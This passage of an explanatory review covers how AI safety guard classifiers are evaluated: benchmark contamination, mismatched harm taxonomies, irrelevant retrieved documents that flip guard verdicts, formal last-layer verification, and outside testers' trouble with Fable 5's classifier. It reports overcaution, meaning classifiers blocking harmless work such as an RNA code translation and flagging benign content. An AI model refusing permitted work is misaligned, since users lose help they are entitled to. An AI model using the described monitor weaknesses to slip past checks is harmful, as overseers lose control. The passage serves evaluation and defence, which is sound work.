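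Young suggests that models may have been trained on the public prompts. The comparison can't establish this, because the new prompts also differed in kind. All but ten were harmful, and many were disguised as business or research requests, while the public ones included 500 ordinary harmless conversations. A small gap between the two scores doesn't prove that a model is good either. No model detected more than about half of the new prompts, so Granite Guardian, whose gap was small, can't have scored much above 56% on the public ones.

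*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and argues that keeping the test set private protects only against the direct type. Another type arises during the test run, so the people who wrote the benchmark can't rule it out in advance.

A model can also have an advantage on test texts it has never seen if its training data was made in a similar way. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data and used WildGuard's test set as one of their nine benchmarks, so GLiGuard could have learned how WildGuard's creators tend to write and label prompts. Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 cases in finance, medicine and law. Their guard model beat WildGuard on it by up to 8.9% for prompts and 15.3% for responses, but they had made their training data by much the same process as the test set, which probably explains part of the lead.

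Guards with different taxonomies are also hard to compare. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a Polish guard model, follows the common practice of letting each model use its own categories and comparing only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". It reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts, even by their own policies. It does not compare recall directly, so a guard could score well simply because it covers few categories.

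*Baszta* (2026), about another Polish guard, is unusually open about these problems. Its developers removed test texts that overlapped with their own training data, but they couldn't check what the competing models had trained on, which may favour those models. But some competitors cover more kinds of harm than the benchmarks do, so flags that are correct under their own rules count as false positives. *Baszta* came first on only one of the four benchmarks.

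*Exstill*, the largest recent comparison, covers 72,229 texts from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. It comes from the maker of one of the models compared, the 4-billion-parameter Polyglot-DC2-Guard. That model scored within one F1 point of the same-size Qwen3Guard but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. An operator comparing only F1 scores would have missed this difference.

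Most of these benchmarks also test the classifier on prompts alone, while a real service may add search results or files. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models and found that even one harmless, irrelevant document could change their classifications. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the frozen test set with such documents added.

### Formal guarantees

Any test covers only the texts someone thought to include. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead try to prove that a classifier flags a whole region of harmful inputs. They run 10,000 harmful texts through the classifier and record the list of numbers that its last layer receives for each one. They then draw a box around these points, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u in each dimension. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so its lowest value in the box is

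z_min = Σ min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b

If z_min gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, take weights of 2 and −1, b = −0.5, and a box from 1 to 3 in one dimension and 0 to 1 in the other. The lowest value is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, above a threshold of 0.5. If the box started at 0 instead of 1 in the first dimension, the lowest value would be −1.5 and the score 0.18, so the proof would fail.

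The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three scored well on ordinary tests, but every box contained points that the classifier would not flag. This doesn't prove that harmful texts get through, because the researchers can't turn a point back into text and some points may not correspond to any text. For the Llama classifier, a single box captured only 23% of new harmful texts. A looser method, which estimates probabilities, gave coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. Because the work so far covers only the last layer and one kind of harm, an operator can't use it to certify a retrained classifier.

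### What outsiders can check

Outside testers had trouble measuring Fable 5's abilities because its classifiers sent some test questions to another model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's apps switched models automatically and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Through the API, a flagged question got a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Testers then had to decide which model's answers to count.

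Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores for both choices. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Anthropic meant to block much of biology at the time, so this figure isn't a false positive rate.

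Other testers had similar problems:

- Artificial Analysis counted fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score.
- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, with some switches happening partway through.
- The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

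Individual users can document false positives. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes how the classifier immediately flagged a request for Fable 5 to help translate an RNA-analysis program into another programming language. One such case is good evidence of a mistake but can't show how common such mistakes are. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a more systematic test, which sent harmless multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It cautions that the results apply only to the time of the test, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

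These updates also make it hard for outsiders to compare versions. Outsiders can save the old verdicts and send the same questions again, but they can't try new questions on a classifier that Anthropic has replaced. They also can't see the classifier's scores or learn what share of its flags on real traffic are correct. Testing for missed harm is even harder, because it means sending harmful requests, which can lead to a ban.

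Outsiders can review what a company publishes, but that can't replace access to the system. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier Anthropic cards and of OpenAI's and Google's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations itself, although external evaluators tested several versions of the model.

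Some outside groups get closer access. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI have attacked versions of Anthropic's classifier system, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. These attacks can reveal harm that the classifier misses. To check a claimed fall in false positives, a group would also need both the old and the retrained classifier and a random sample of real traffic. Reviewing that sample would raise the same privacy problems as any other review of users' conversations.
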